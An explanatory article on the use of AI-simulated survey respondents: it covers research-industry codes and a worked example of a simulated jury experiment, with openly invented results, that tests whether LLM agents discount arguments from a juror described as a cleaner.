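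Market research has similar rules. The latest code from the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, an industry association, defines responsibilities for synthetic data and personas and emphasises transparency and human oversight, according to Daily Research News Online. More than 60 associations endorse the code. The 2026 edition of ISO 20252, the international standard for market and social research, adds material on AI, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*.

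Some organisations go further than these codes. The Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, its methods chief Courtney Kennedy said in a Q&A covered in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). FiftyPlusOne, which aggregates polls, excludes synthetic ones.

AAPOR's code does not forbid simulation or set a minimum level of accuracy. Rothschild and colleagues say researchers should check whether a simulation measures the right thing, how accurate it is, whether it changes with the prompt or model, and whether it gives the same result when repeated. They also recommend including at least some human respondents, even in a study that mainly uses synthetic ones.

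### A worked example: the simulated jury

Existing simulations don't show whether jurors take an argument less seriously when it comes from a fellow juror who is a cleaner rather than an accountant. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) varied the profiles of simulated jurors and the backgrounds of defendants, but left out the discussion between jurors.

The researcher writes a new case, since the models were trained on the famous ones. A witness says she saw the defendant steal a bicycle at night. Five jurors read the evidence and vote privately. A sixth, Juror 3, then argues in a prewritten message that the witness could not have seen the thief's face because the street light was broken. The message stays the same in every run, and only the description of Juror 3 changes, giving the juror one of two jobs. Neither job provides special knowledge of what the witness could have seen.

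In one condition, Juror 3 has no description. In another, there is no message, and each listener writes down its own thoughts before voting again. All five listeners are default agents, so that their identities don't affect this first test. The results might look like these, which are invented.

| Source of the argument | Listeners who switch to "not guilty" |
|---|---|
| Accountant | 42% |
| Juror with no description | 41% |
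| Cleaner | 30% |
| No message | 28% |

Listeners switched 12 percentage points more often when the speaker was an accountant than when the speaker was a cleaner. Compared with a juror given no description, this gap is almost entirely a penalty for the cleaner. With no message, 28% of listeners switched anyway, so the argument itself adds 13 points when the speaker has no description but only 2 when the speaker is a cleaner.

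The researcher then varies the wording. "Juror 3, a cleaner" could become "occupation: cleaner", or Juror 3 could mention coming straight from a cleaning shift. If the gap appears with only one version, it probably reflects the prompt's wording more than attitudes to cleaners. Using several cases, arguments and models would reduce the risk that the result depends on some other detail of the set-up. The researcher should also repeat the test with listeners who have personas, because their identities may affect whom they believe.

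In a second stage, the jurors talk freely for several rounds. Juror 3 now writes its own messages and may argue differently as a cleaner than as an accountant. Comparing the two stages shows whether the effect comes mainly from the listeners' reaction to the label or from how the agent plays the role.

None of this shows whether real jurors behave the same way. Testing that requires groups of five people to read the same case in a text chat and receive the same message from a scripted sixth juror, whom the researcher randomly describes as a cleaner or an accountant. The researcher should tell participants about the script afterwards, and must analyse each jury as a unit because people who talk to one another don't give independent answers.

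Such a comparison needs many participants. Suppose that about a third of them switch and that switching is slightly correlated within each jury (0.1). With 60 juries for each description, or 600 people in total, the gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If the human gap came out at 4 points, the researcher could not rule out the simulation's 12. With 120 juries for each description, or 1,200 people, the margin would fall to about 6 points, which is small enough to tell the two apart.
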